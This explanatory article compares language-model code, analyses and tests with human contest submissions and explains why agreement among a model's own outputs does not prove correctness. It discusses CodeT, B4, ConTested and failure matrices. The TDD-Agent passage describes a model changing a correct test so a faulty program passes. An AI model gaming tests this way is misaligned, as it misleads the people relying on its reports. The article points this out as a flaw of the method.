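# How a language model's own solutions and tests differ from human-written ones, and why internal agreement does not show a match

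## What is being compared: analysis, code and tests from models and from people

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write a program from a description in ordinary language. The same model can also write an analysis explaining how to solve the problem, and tests for its program. People have long produced all three for programming contests, where a website sets a problem, participants submit programs and an automatic judge runs each program on hidden tests. Researchers can therefore use contest archives to compare model output with human work. The comparison matters in practice because developers let models check their own code and AI laboratories train models on programs and tests that models wrote. In both settings, an analysis, program and tests from the same model can agree with one another and still be wrong, so their agreement does not show that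 the program is correct.

### One problem, many answers

A language model generates text one token (a short piece of text) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce different programs. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. A model's answers to a problem therefore form a distribution, and any single program is one sample from it.

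A single draw from a model can mislead. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. On three of those problems, the chance that one draw from the largest Codex model passed the tests was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The easiest of the three was to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, and the hardest was to write one that undoes a simple letter-rotating code. Over the whole set, the model solved 28.8% of problems with one draw each and 70.2% with a hundred draws each.

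The programs that people submit to a contest also form a distribution, but they come from many people making a few attempts each, whereas a model's programs are repeated samples from one model. A *solution* here is any complete program submitted for a stated problem, right or wrong. For *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,840 recent problems from the contest sites AtCoder, Codeforces and Nowcoder, with an average of about 37 incorrect user submissions per problem. Such a collection is a *human reference set*, the human-written solutions or tests that researchers compare model output with. It represents the people who entered those contests, not programmers in general.

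### What a test contains, and what passing it means

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a *test* as an input paired with an *expected output*. A program passes if it runs on the input without error and its output matches the expected one. Software engineers also call the expected output the oracle, and it is harder to get right than the input. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Anyone can pick 1900 as an input, but writing "false" as the expected output requires knowing that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. For most real programs, nobody knows the right outputs beforehand, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

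Models can make elementary mistakes in a test's expected output. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) reports a model-written test that gave 15 as the expected output where the arithmetic mean was 8. The paper also examines 54 model-written programs that passed a benchmark's own tests but failed the tests the model had written with them. When the researchers replaced the model's program with the benchmark's accepted one, 53 of the 54 cases still failed. The paper notes that wrong expected outputs are only one possible cause, since a test can also call a helper function that exists only in the model's program or assume a different range of inputs. These cases show that a model's code and tests sometimes disagree.

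A *reference solution*, a program that everyone concerned accepts as correct, can compute the expected outputs so that the model supplies only inputs. Ma and colleagues also asked models for 50 complete tests per problem, with both inputs and expected outputs, and found that only a small share survived a check against the reference solution. Mughal and Bilal rank an independently developed reference above a comparison among existing programs, and rank last the consensus of several programs written by one model. Their ranking is conceptual, based on independence rather than measured error rates.

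With tests in hand, the usual score is *pass@1*, the share of problems that a model solves at the first attempt. Because a single draw is noisy, researchers often take $n$ draws per problem, count the $c$ that pass, and average an estimate over problems. For the more general question of whether at least one of $k$ draws passes, the estimate in the Codex paper is

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right],$$

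which for $k = 1$ reduces to the average of $c/n$. "Solves" here means no more than "passes the tests available", and HumanEval has 7.7 of them per problem on average. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) names as its main risk that people will take a passing set of tests for proof of correctness.

### The Coding Triangle

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current framing of how a model's analysis, code and tests relate to one another and to what people write. It divides programming ability into three corners: the editorial, the code and the cases. An editorial, a term from programming contests, is a *written analysis* of how to solve the problem, and the cases are the tests. Material for any corner can come from a model or from people. Six arrows connect the corners, each representing how one kind of material affects how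 another is produced. The researchers could therefore give a model a human editorial in place of its own and see whether its code improved.

The editorial, the code and the test cases are scored separately. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades the editorial against the official one. The code is scored by its pass@1 on the official tests. For the test cases, the model being evaluated writes the inputs and the official solution computes the outputs. A problem counts as a success only if the resulting tests reject every wrong human submission that the official tests reject. The editorial grade is less objective than the other scores because it depends on a model's judgement, so Zhang and colleagues left editorials out when they compared models with people.

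The paper describes its material as 200 problems from AtCoder Beginner Contests 175 to 374. That range covers 200 contests with several problems each, so the figure may well mean 200 at each level of difficulty. The main models were DeepSeek-V3, two versions of Qwen2.5 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, all from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are little guide to how current systems perform. The central claim, which is less likely to date, is that a model's analysis, code and tests can be consistent with one another while showing a "significant distribution shift" from human work, with wrong programs from models failing on much the same tests as one another.

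### A small case in which everything agrees

An invented problem gives integers $a$ and $b$, with $a$ no larger than $b$, and asks for a program that prints how many integers there are from $a$ to $b$, including both ends. For 3 and 7, the integers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the answer is 5. In general, the answer is $b - a + 1$.

Suppose a model overlooks the words "including both ends" and leaves out $b$. Its written analysis and its program both give the count as $b - a$. In its test, the input is 3 and 7 and the expected output is 4, so the program passes. The analysis, program and test agree with each other, but all three are wrong. A correct program would print 5 and fail this test.

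This is a *shared error*, a single mistake that appears in two or more solutions, or in both code and tests. The test's input is fine, but its expected output is wrong. If a reference solution had computed that output, the test would have been "3 and 7, expect 5" and would have caught the mistake. More tests based on the same misreading would not have helped.

### Two meanings of self-consistency

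Researchers call this kind of internal agreement self-consistency, but the term is better known for a different use. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) draws many answers to one question from one model and keeps the most frequent, on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree in their final answers more often than incorrect ones do. On a set of school mathematics problems, voting over 40 draws raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Agreement across samples is therefore some evidence that an answer is correct. It is weaker evidence when the model misreads the problem statement in most of its draws, because the majority answer to the counting problem is then 4.

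Voting needs a rule for when two answers are the same. Numbers can be compared directly, but two programs can differ in every line and still behave alike. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) has the model write 100 tests per problem and treats two programs as the same answer if they give the same results on all of them, so even the vote depends on the model's own tests.

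The other use concerns *agreement across artefacts*, where a model's analysis, code and tests for one problem fit together. Min, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Accuracy*, study a version of this by having a model write a program from a description, describe that program, then write a new program from the new description. The model is self-consistent if the meaning stays the same at every step. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct program and summarised it correctly, but failed to produce an equivalent program from its own summary. Their definition deliberately excludes whether the initial program was correct, and they note that a model can be self-consistent and inaccurate if it preserves the same error, which is what happens in the counting example. Among the eleven models they tested, the more accurate ones were not necessarily more self-consistent.

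Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Large Language Models in Coding Through Multi-Perspective Self-Consistency*, use both kinds of consistency together to choose among candidate programs, calling them intra-consistency (across samples) and inter-consistency (across artefacts). Their method assumes that two outputs which agree are either both correct or both incorrect. This assumption holds for the counting program and its test, which are both incorrect, but it doesn't show whether outputs that agree are correct.

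### Mistakes, correct programs, and what tests catch

We can compare models and people on the mistakes in their wrong programs, how they write correct programs, or what their tests catch. Each comparison needs a different measurement, as the counting problem illustrates.

For mistakes, the basic record is the *failure pattern*, the list of tests that a solution passes and fails. Zhang and colleagues call it a performance vector and write 1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. Here are three wrong programs for the counting problem, run on tests with correct expected outputs:

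| Wrong program | 3 to 7 (expect 5) | −2 to 3 (expect 6) | 1 to 3,000,000,000 (expect 3,000,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints $b - a$ | fails | fails | fails |
| Ignores minus signs | passes | fails | passes |
| Stores numbers in 32 bits, so nothing above 2,147,483,647 fits | passes | passes | fails |

The patterns differ because the programs contain different mistakes. If twenty programs from a model all had the top row's pattern while twenty human programs were spread over all three rows, the model and the people would differ in which mistakes they made, even though all forty programs were wrong.

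Failure patterns can't distinguish one correct program from another, because correct programs fail no tests. For example, one programmer might print $b - a + 1$, while another loops through the integers from $a$ to $b$ and counts them. Given enough time, both programs print the right answer, so a reader can tell them apart only by comparing their text, structure or choice of algorithm.

Ma and colleagues give two measures for tests. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong solutions that a set of tests rejects. For a single wrong solution $S$ and a set $T$ of input-output pairs $(I, O)$, it is the probability that $S(I) \neq O$ for at least one pair in $T$. *Verifier accuracy* is the share of problems for which the tests reject every known wrong solution. With only the test "3 to 7", the detection rate over the three programs above is one in three. Adding "−2 to 3" raises it to two in three,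 but the problem still scores zero for verifier accuracy until the large number is also added.

Verifier accuracy is a much stricter standard than detection rate when there are many wrong solutions, because the tests must catch all of them. If tests caught each of 37 wrong submissions with probability 0.95, independently, they would catch all 37 only about 15% of the time. The best method in the paper, which shows a model both correct and incorrect human solutions before it designs tests, reached a detection rate of 90.62% and a verifier accuracy of 32.58%. Independent misses at that detection rate would give a verifier accuracy under 3% for 37 submissions, so real misses seem to cluster on particular problems.

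Both measures are meaningful only if the expected outputs are correct. The model's faulty test, "3 and 7, expect 4", rejects two of the three wrong programs in the table, but it also rejects every correct program.

### Gap, drift, and the difference between matching people and being right

A *gap* is a difference between model output and the human reference set at one moment. *Drift* is a change in that gap over time, especially over successive rounds of training on model-generated data. The "distribution shift" in *Coding Triangle* is a gap, because *Coding Triangle* compared finished models with stored human submissions and did not train any. Observing drift would require measuring the gap at least twice, on the same problems and against the same human reference set.

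Making a model's code more like human code is also a different aim from making it correct. The Codex paper says that a model trained to predict the next token will write code as similar as possible to its training data. As a result, when a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when instructed to write correct code. Similarity to a correct human program is also a poor guide to whether a program is correct. In the same paper, Chen, Tworek and colleagues scored Codex's programs by how closely their text matched the reference solutions, and the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily.

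The goal for code is correctness, not resemblance to what people write. A model that matched contest participants perfectly would make their 32-bit mistakes as often as they do. A model that always printed $b - a + 1$ would differ sharply from the participants, but that difference would not need correcting. A gap between model and human code is therefore mainly interesting for what it reveals about the errors that remain. Tests that have to judge programs written by people, however, need to catch the mistakes people make. If they catch only the mistakes a model tends to make, they will reject $b - a$ but accept the 32-bit program.

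## Why agreement does not establish correctness or a match with people

Agreement is easy to measure because it requires no reference solution or human work, only more output from the same model. Researchers use it to choose among a model's answers, and it often improves the choice. It fails when a model repeats its mistakes, because agreement does not distinguish a repeated wrong answer from a right one.

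### Majority voting

Majority voting returns the most common of several sampled answers. Wang and colleagues sampled the answers independently and expected the wrong ones to differ from one another.

The draws are independent, since no draw influences another. But they all come from the same distribution, so more draws only give a more accurate estimate of what this model tends to answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting approaches 100% accuracy if more than half of the answers are right, and can still work at 30% if the wrong answers are diverse. Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. If 30% of answers are right and the rest spread evenly over ten wrong values, each wrong value gets 7% and the right answer wins. If instead 40% of answers come from one misreading, the misreading wins, and drawing a thousand answers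 rather than forty makes that nearly certain.

Wang and colleagues' results fit this condition. Voting added 17.9 percentage points to PaLM-540B's accuracy on the school mathematics problems, but it raised the accuracy of UL2-20B, a much weaker model, only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a task of joining the last letters of four words, UL2-20B scored 0.0% with and without voting, since a vote can't select an answer the model almost never gives.

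Voting can also supply a test's expected output. *DuET* (2026) takes a weighted vote over results, some from running generated code and some from a language model tracing the steps itself. A misreading behind most of those results would therefore end up in the test.

### CodeT: choosing a program with self-written tests

CodeT, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, takes programs and tests sampled from the same model for the same problem. It runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, then returns any program from the highest-scoring group.

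The method rests on two stated assumptions: the programs and tests are independent random samples, and wrong programs are so varied that two of them will rarely pass the same tests by chance.

Multiplying the two counts can help even when the second assumption fails. In one HumanEval problem, the program must check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. Among the samples, 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while 30 programs that handled the boundary wrongly passed 226. Counting tests alone would have selected the wrong group, but CodeT selected the right one because its product was 13,298, compared with 6,780 for the other. Over all of HumanEval, CodeT raised the strongest Codex model's pass@1 from 47.0% to 65.8%. On CodeContests, a much harder set, pass@1 rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

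On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, a weaker Codex model wrote a correct program but CodeT did not rank it in the top group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues inspected these cases by hand. They attributed 20% to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, uncovered corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description. In one ambiguous case, the sort order of a list depended on the sum of its first and last values. Four programs that added up the whole list outranked three that added only those two values.

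Tests from another model can help. With CodeT, the openly available model CodeGen scored 36.7% on HumanEval using its own tests and 47.7% using tests from the strongest Codex model. But the Codex tests were also more accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from their independence from CodeGen.

Researchers still use this kind of agreement. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) includes CodeT as a baseline. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) notes that self-consistency does not guarantee correct code or tests, then adapts CodeT's agreement check to filter out invalid tests. That filter will keep a wrong test if enough programs share its mistake.

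*TDD-Agent* (2026) uses agreement to decide when to stop. The model writes tests, then a program, and runs the program against them. If the program passes, the model is prompted to consider strengthening the tests, but it may finish if it is confident. If the program fails, the model may revise the program, the tests or both. This helps when a test is wrong, but it also lets the model change a correct test to fit a faulty program. For example, a model that had misread the counting problem could change a correct "3 and 7, expect 5" to "expect 4", and the faulty program would then pass.

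### B4: the same choice as a problem in probability

In *B4*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) work out the best choice that anyone could make from a table of which programs pass which tests. Their method takes that table and returns the group of programs with the highest estimated probability of being correct. It is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from prior beliefs and updates them on the evidence. The beliefs concern four unknown rates:

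- the share of programs that are right
- the share of tests that are right
- the chance that a wrong program passes a right test
- the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test

The calculation assumes that the correctness of the programs is independent of the correctness of the tests. It also assumes that whether a program passes a test depends only on whether each is correct, which rules out any further connection between their mistakes. Finally, B4 uses a prior under which wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, since a program would have to match the test's particular flaw by accident. Chen, Liu and colleagues measured how often this happened for five models on HumanEval and found the rate close to zero on most problems.

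In the counting problem, however, the faulty program passes the faulty test because both come from the same misreading. Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that misinterpretation can raise this rate, and that programs with similar errors may pass and fail together. They leave such dependence to future research.

Their analysis also shows when CodeT fails. If the tests stay fixed and more programs are sampled, the chance that CodeT prefers a given wrong group approaches 0 if right programs are common enough, and 1 if they are too rare. For example, suppose 20% of programs are right and pass ten tests, while 15% share one mistake and pass fifteen. Among 100 programs, the expected scores are $20 \times 10 = 200$ for the right group and $15 \times 15 = 225$ for the wrong one, so CodeT might still pick the right group by luck. Among 10,000 programs, the expected scores have the same ratio but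 luck matters far less, so CodeT almost always picks the wrong group.

B4 selects correct programs more often than CodeT when few of the samples are correct. On competition-level problems where fewer than half of the sampled programs were correct, it raised the success rate from 16.0% to 24.0%. The comparison excluded problems where every program was wrong, since no method could choose well there. It therefore measures how well B4 chooses when the set contains a correct program, but doesn't help a user determine whether it does.

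### What disagreement proves

Suppose each input has exactly one right output, and run two programs sampled from the same model on a random input. If their outputs differ, at least one is wrong. Let $d$ be the probability that they differ and $e$ the probability that a single program is wrong. Then

$$d \le P(\text{first is wrong}) + P(\text{second is wrong}) = 2e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e \ge \frac{d}{2}.$$

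A disagreement rate $d$ of 30% therefore means an error rate $e$ of at least 15%. Because the draws are independent, both programs are right with probability at least $(1-e)^2$, which raises the minimum error rate to $1 - \sqrt{1-d}$, or about 16.3%.

Although disagreement between programs proves that there is an error, agreement puts no upper limit on the error rate. If the programs always agree, they may all give the right output or all give the same wrong one, so the error rate on any single input is either 0 or 100%. Over many inputs, the average can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

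Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) prove the same bound in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, showing that the disagreement rate, which they call incoherence, is at most twice the error rate. Disagreement therefore shows that a model makes errors on a task, but not which program is wrong. The bound requires that there be only one right output. If a problem asks for any prime factor of 12, two correct programs can disagree because one prints 2 and the other prints 3.

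### How often errors repeat across samples

Valentin and colleagues also measured how much error a check for disagreement misses. They tested 16 models from mid-2025 or earlier on HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 426 short Python tasks. For each task, they sampled ten programs, ran them on about 1,000 inputs, and compared the outputs with those of a reference solution. They derived these inputs from the benchmarks' own inputs because they suspected that a model's code might look better on inputs generated by the same model.

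| Average over 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 11% |
| Disagreement rate | 12% | 6% |
| Tasks with errors where programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Error rate on tasks with no disagreement | 19% | 5% |

About a third of the tasks with errors showed no disagreement. The averages also imply a minimum rate of repeated errors. On MBPP, a randomly chosen program was wrong 30% of the time, but two programs disagreed only 12% of the time. So in at least 18% of comparisons, the first program was wrong and the second made the same error. Excluding the one in ten comparisons that pair a program with itself lowers this to about 17%. When one MBPP program gave a wrong output, another program sampled from the same model therefore repeated it more than half the time. The same calculation for HumanEval gives at least 40%.

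Some of these repeated "errors" on MBPP may be reasonable readings of vague instructions. In *ConTested*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025) point to a task that asks for "the maximum aggregate from the list of tuples" and gives no example. When they asked OpenAI's o1 for the expected outputs of selected tests, 48.3% of its answers on MBPP disagreed with the reference solutions, compared with 8.6% on HumanEval. The HumanEval figures are therefore better evidence that models repeat real mistakes.

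Drawing more programs exposes some of the hidden errors. For GPT-4o on MBPP, going from ten programs to fifty raised the share of faulty tasks with visible disagreement from 72% to 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 had a larger effect, from 54% to 81%. Lowering the temperature makes a model's programs agree more whether or not they are right, so more agreement does not necessarily indicate more confidence.

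### When agreement does track correctness

Even so, the table shows that agreement is some evidence of correctness. On tasks with no disagreement, the error rate was 19% on MBPP, compared with an average of 30%, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with an average of 11%. Across tasks, the rank correlation between disagreement and error averaged 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval, where 1 would mean that both put the tasks in the same order. Ranking the 16 models by how many tasks showed disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by pass@1, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. In mathematics, Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the majority answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested low agreement as a sign that a model is unsure.

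Agreement works in these cases because the models are often right and many of their mistakes vary from one draw to the next. An arithmetic error or an off-by-one index in a single draw will show up as disagreement. Agreement is least reliable on problems where a model usually misinterprets the problem statement, as in many of CodeT's failures. Average correlations can still be high if such problems are a minority. High correlations support using disagreement to find suspect code or to compare models of very different strength, but they don't support treating agreement on one problem as proof.

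### How much a passed test should change the estimate

A simple calculation shows how shared errors weaken a passed test. Suppose that 30% of a model's programs are wrong, that its tests never reject a right program, and that they catch a fraction $t$ of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a program is wrong after it passes is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3\,(1-t)}{0.3\,(1-t) + 0.7}.$$

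Suppose a program has a 30% chance of being wrong before testing, and correct programs always pass. If the tests catch 80% of wrong programs, the chance that a passing program is wrong is $0.06/0.76$, or about 8%. If shared errors reduce the catch rate to 20%, that chance is $0.24/0.94$, or about 26%, which is barely below the original 30%.

Adding tests helps only if they can catch different mistakes. If ten tests each had an independent 20% chance of catching a wrong program, about 11% of wrong programs would pass all ten, and the chance of error after a pass would fall to about 4%. But if 80% of the wrong programs contain a misreading that every test shares, the ten tests together catch only 20%, and the chance of error after a pass stays at 26% however many such tests the model writes.

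Assuming that tests never reject a correct program also overstates their reliability. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, 37.7% of model-written tests were wrong. Passing is evidence that a program is correct only if correct programs pass more often than wrong ones. If 30% of programs are wrong, and 80% of those pass but only half of the correct ones do, a program that passes has about a 41% chance of being wrong.

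In one HumanEval problem, two sets of $n$ cars drive towards each other on a straight road, and the program must count the collisions. Every car in one set meets every car in the other, so the answer is $n^2$. The group with the most support contained 44 programs, all of them wrong, and 34 tests, 32 of them wrong. Some of the programs computed $n(n-1)/2$, the number of pairs within a single set of $n$ cars. One used the formula and another counted the pairs in a loop, so programs with quite different code shared the same misunderstanding. The two correct programs were in the group with the least support.

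### Correcting the vote with a person's answer

ConTested, Dong and colleagues' method, brings in information from outside the model. It finds the test that the fewest programs pass and asks the user for the correct output for that test's input. The model then tries to repair the programs that fail the corrected test, and ConTested discards any that the model can't repair. The process repeats until a program passes every test or no unchecked tests remain. For the car problem, the selected test gave 23 for nine cars. Correcting that to 81 left only programs that agreed on the right answer.

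Most of the evaluation simulated the user. When GPT-3.5 wrote the code and the reference solution supplied the corrections, pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 68.4% to 93.7%, compared with 78.1% for CodeT. The method averaged about 4.5 corrections per problem across the three benchmarks. Corrections from a reference solution are always right, so these results are close to a best case. On MBPP, pass@1 reached 83.9% with the reference solution's corrections but only 74.3% with o1's.

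Dong and colleagues also ran a small study with six doctoral students and six professional developers on 40 problems. Participants who corrected tests got a correct program 91.3% of the time and took an average of 100 seconds. Those who wrote the code themselves succeeded 70.0% of the time and took 240 seconds.

ConTested still relies on agreement when every program passes a test. It then accepts the output without asking the user, on the grounds that all the programs are unlikely to make the same mistake. But Valentin and colleagues found no disagreement on about a third of the tasks with errors. Asking the user about a few unanimous tests as well would give the method some chance of finding such errors.

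### Why agreement says nothing about people

Neither agreement across artefacts nor agreement across samples involves a human solution. Replacing the human reference set with a different one would not change the model's self-consistency.

Suppose two authors are asked to count the integers from $a$ to $b$. The first always prints $b - a + 1$, explains the formula and writes the test "3 and 7, expect 5". The second always loops through the integers, explains the loop and writes the test "−2 and 3, expect 6". Each author's analysis, program and test agree, and each produces the same solution every time, so both are perfectly self-consistent, but they have no solution in common. If every human participant had used the formula, the first author would match people completely and the second would not match them at all.

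High agreement among a model's programs can even rule out a match with people's programs. Suppose 60% of the programs that people submit to a contest are right and the others all contain different mistakes. Two submissions chosen at random then behave alike only about 36% of the time, because both have to be right. Programs from a model that reproduced this distribution exactly would agree just as rarely, so a model whose programs always behave alike can't match it, whether they are all right or all wrong.

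## How to measure the gap between model and human programs

Comparing a model's programs with people's requires programs from both for the same problems and a way to score how much they differ. Researchers can compare wrong programs by their failure patterns, and correct ones by their text, structure or algorithm. How they sample the programs matters as much as which measure they use, because any of these measures can show a gap that comes from how the programs were collected rather than from who wrote them.

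### The failure matrix

For each problem, Zhang and colleagues arrange the results in a table, or *failure matrix*. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect solutions to the problem from models and from people.
2. Run every solution on the same tests.
3. Give each solution a row and each test a column, and enter 1 for a pass and −1 for a fail.
4. Remove the solutions that pass every test.

Correct solutions all have the same row, so leaving them in would make a group with more of them look more uniform. For the counting problem, the three wrong programs were one that prints $b - a$, one that ignores minus signs and one that runs out of room at 32 bits. In that order, their matrix is

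$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two rows match. It multiplies the rows entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the rows' lengths. When every entry is 1 or −1, a row over $T$ tests has length $\sqrt{T}$, so the formula reduces to

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{2D}{T},$$

where $D$ is the number of tests on which the two solutions have different results. Identical rows score 1 and opposite rows score −1. The program that prints $b - a$ and the one that ignores minus signs differ on two of the three tests, so their similarity is $1 - 4/3$, or about −0.33.

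Zhang and colleagues also count the *distinct failure patterns*, which are the different rows of the matrix. The matrix above has three. A fourth program that looped from $a$ towards $b$ and stopped one short would not add a pattern, because it would fail all three tests, as $b - a$ does.

### What a count of patterns can hide

The number of distinct failure patterns rises with the number of programs. Suppose a source produces ten patterns, all equally likely. Among $n$ wrong programs, the average number of distinct patterns is $10(1 - 0.9^n)$, which is 4.1 for five programs and almost ten for fifty. A researcher who compared five wrong programs from a model with fifty from people would, on average, find more than twice as many patterns in the human programs, even if both sources had the same ten. To avoid this, the researcher can repeatedly draw five of the human programs at random and average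 the number of distinct patterns across draws.

The count also depends on the tests. With a single test, all wrong programs show the same pattern of one failure. With $T$ tests, they can show up to $2^T - 1$ patterns. Counts from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same tests.

The same mistake can also produce different failure patterns. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two American universities write the same missile-defence program independently. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. In a million tests, this mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed.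 The second program failed only where the first did, but someone counting distinct patterns would still count two.

Different faults can also produce identical test results, as Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) note in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They therefore read about 650 faulty programs by hand to find the causes. A failure matrix is a quick way to find programs that may share a mistake, but someone still has to read the code to confirm it.

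### Why cosine similarity runs high

A test that both programs pass counts toward their cosine similarity. Nearly correct programs pass most tests, so their shared passes can outweigh differences in which tests they fail. Suppose two programs each fail five tests out of 100. If they share no failures, their results differ on ten tests, but their similarity is still 0.80. If they share four failures, their results differ on two tests and their similarity is 0.96. The similarity of these two programs can therefore range only from 0.80, when they share no failures, to 1, when their failures are identical.

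The similarity of unrelated programs also depends on how often they fail. If two programs fail fractions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of the tests, and their failures fall at random, their expected similarity is

$$(1 - 2f_1)(1 - 2f_2).$$

If two programs fail tests independently of each other, their expected similarity is 0.81 when each fails 5% of the tests, but 0.16 when each fails 30%. A group of nearly correct programs can therefore look much more uniform than a group of poor ones, even if no two programs share a mistake. Zhang and colleagues report similarities above 0.8 for most pairs of model solutions, which is hard to interpret without the failure rates.

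### Correcting for chance

Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of shared failures with the number that chance would produce. Suppose that one program fails $F_1$ of the $T$ tests and another fails $F_2$. If the second program's failures fell on tests at random, each would have a probability of $F_1/T$ of hitting a test that the first program also fails. The expected number of shared failures is therefore

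$$E = \frac{F_1 F_2}{T}.$$

The actual number varies around $E$ according to the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. Its variance is

$$V = \frac{F_1 F_2 (T - F_1)(T - F_2)}{T^2 (T - 1)}.$$

If the programs share $O$ failures, their score is $Z = (O - E)/\sqrt{V}$. A score near 0 means that the overlap is about what chance would give, and a positive score means that the programs fail together more often than that. For two programs that each fail five of 100 tests, $E$ is 0.25 and $V$ is about 0.228, which gives these results:

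| Shared failures | Cosine similarity | $Z$ | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.84 | +1.6 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.96 | +7.9 | about 1 in 158,000 |
| 5 | 1.00 | +9.9 | about 1 in 75 million |

The cosine similarities are all high, but $Z$ clearly separates the pair with no shared failures from the pair with four.

$Z$ depends on the number of tests as well as on the overlap. Two programs with identical failure patterns score $\sqrt{T - 1}$ however many tests they fail, which is 3 with ten tests and about 4.5 with 21. Nogueira and colleagues wrote ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of 20.6 tests of edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of the allowed range. Their scores on the two kinds of test are therefore not directly comparable. Dividing $Z$ by $\sqrt{T - 1}$ corrects for this and gives the standard correlation coefficient,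 which is at most 1. For the pair that shares four failures, it is 0.79.

### When some tests are harder than others

The formula for $E$ assumes that a program's failures are equally likely to fall on any test. Knight and Leveson made a similar assumption when they ran their 27 programs on a million tests. On 1,255 of the tests, more than one program failed, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. Their test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at their chosen significance level. They suggested that the students might have made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

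Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already described coincident errors mathematically. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the model in terms of the difficulty $\theta(x)$ of an input $x$, which is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs written independently both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

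$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If every input were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the joint failure rate of two programs would equal the square of the average failure rate. Any variation in difficulty makes shared failures more common, even if the programmers never communicated. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Squaring that gives a joint failure rate of about 0.0034%, but the true rate is 0.37%, or 110 times as high.

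The same effect can produce a large $Z$. Suppose that ten of the 100 tests are hard and no program fails the other 90. Two programs that each fail five of the hard tests at random share 2.5 failures on average, which gives an average $Z$ of +4.7. A high $Z$ therefore shows that failures cluster on the same tests, but this may be because those tests are hard rather than because the authors are similar.

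Nogueira and colleagues reduce the problem by scoring edge cases separately from ordinary tests, though they acknowledge that difficulty can still vary within each group. A better check is to compute $Z$ on the same tests for pairs of model programs, pairs of human programs, and mixed pairs with one of each. If all three averages are similar, the tests probably explain the overlap. If the model pairs score much higher than the human pairs, the model's failures are concentrated on fewer tests than people's are. Low scores for mixed pairs would suggest that different tests are hard for models and for people, which is possible because difficulty in this statistical model depends on how the programs were written.

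### Comparing the structure of correct programs

Software can compare correct programs by their structure. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, combine four scores, each out of 100, into a weighted average:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha \cdot \text{BLEU} + \beta \cdot \text{BLEU}_{\text{weighted}} + \gamma \cdot \text{Match}_{\text{syntax}} + \delta \cdot \text{Match}_{\text{data flow}}.$$

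BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many short sequences of words or symbols two texts share. The weighted version gives a programming language's keywords, such as "return", five times the weight of other symbols.

The syntax score is based on each program's *syntax tree*, a diagram of how its statements and expressions fit inside one another. The score is the share of the reference program's sub-trees that also appear in the other program. The names at the ends of the branches are removed before the comparison, so renaming a variable doesn't change the score.

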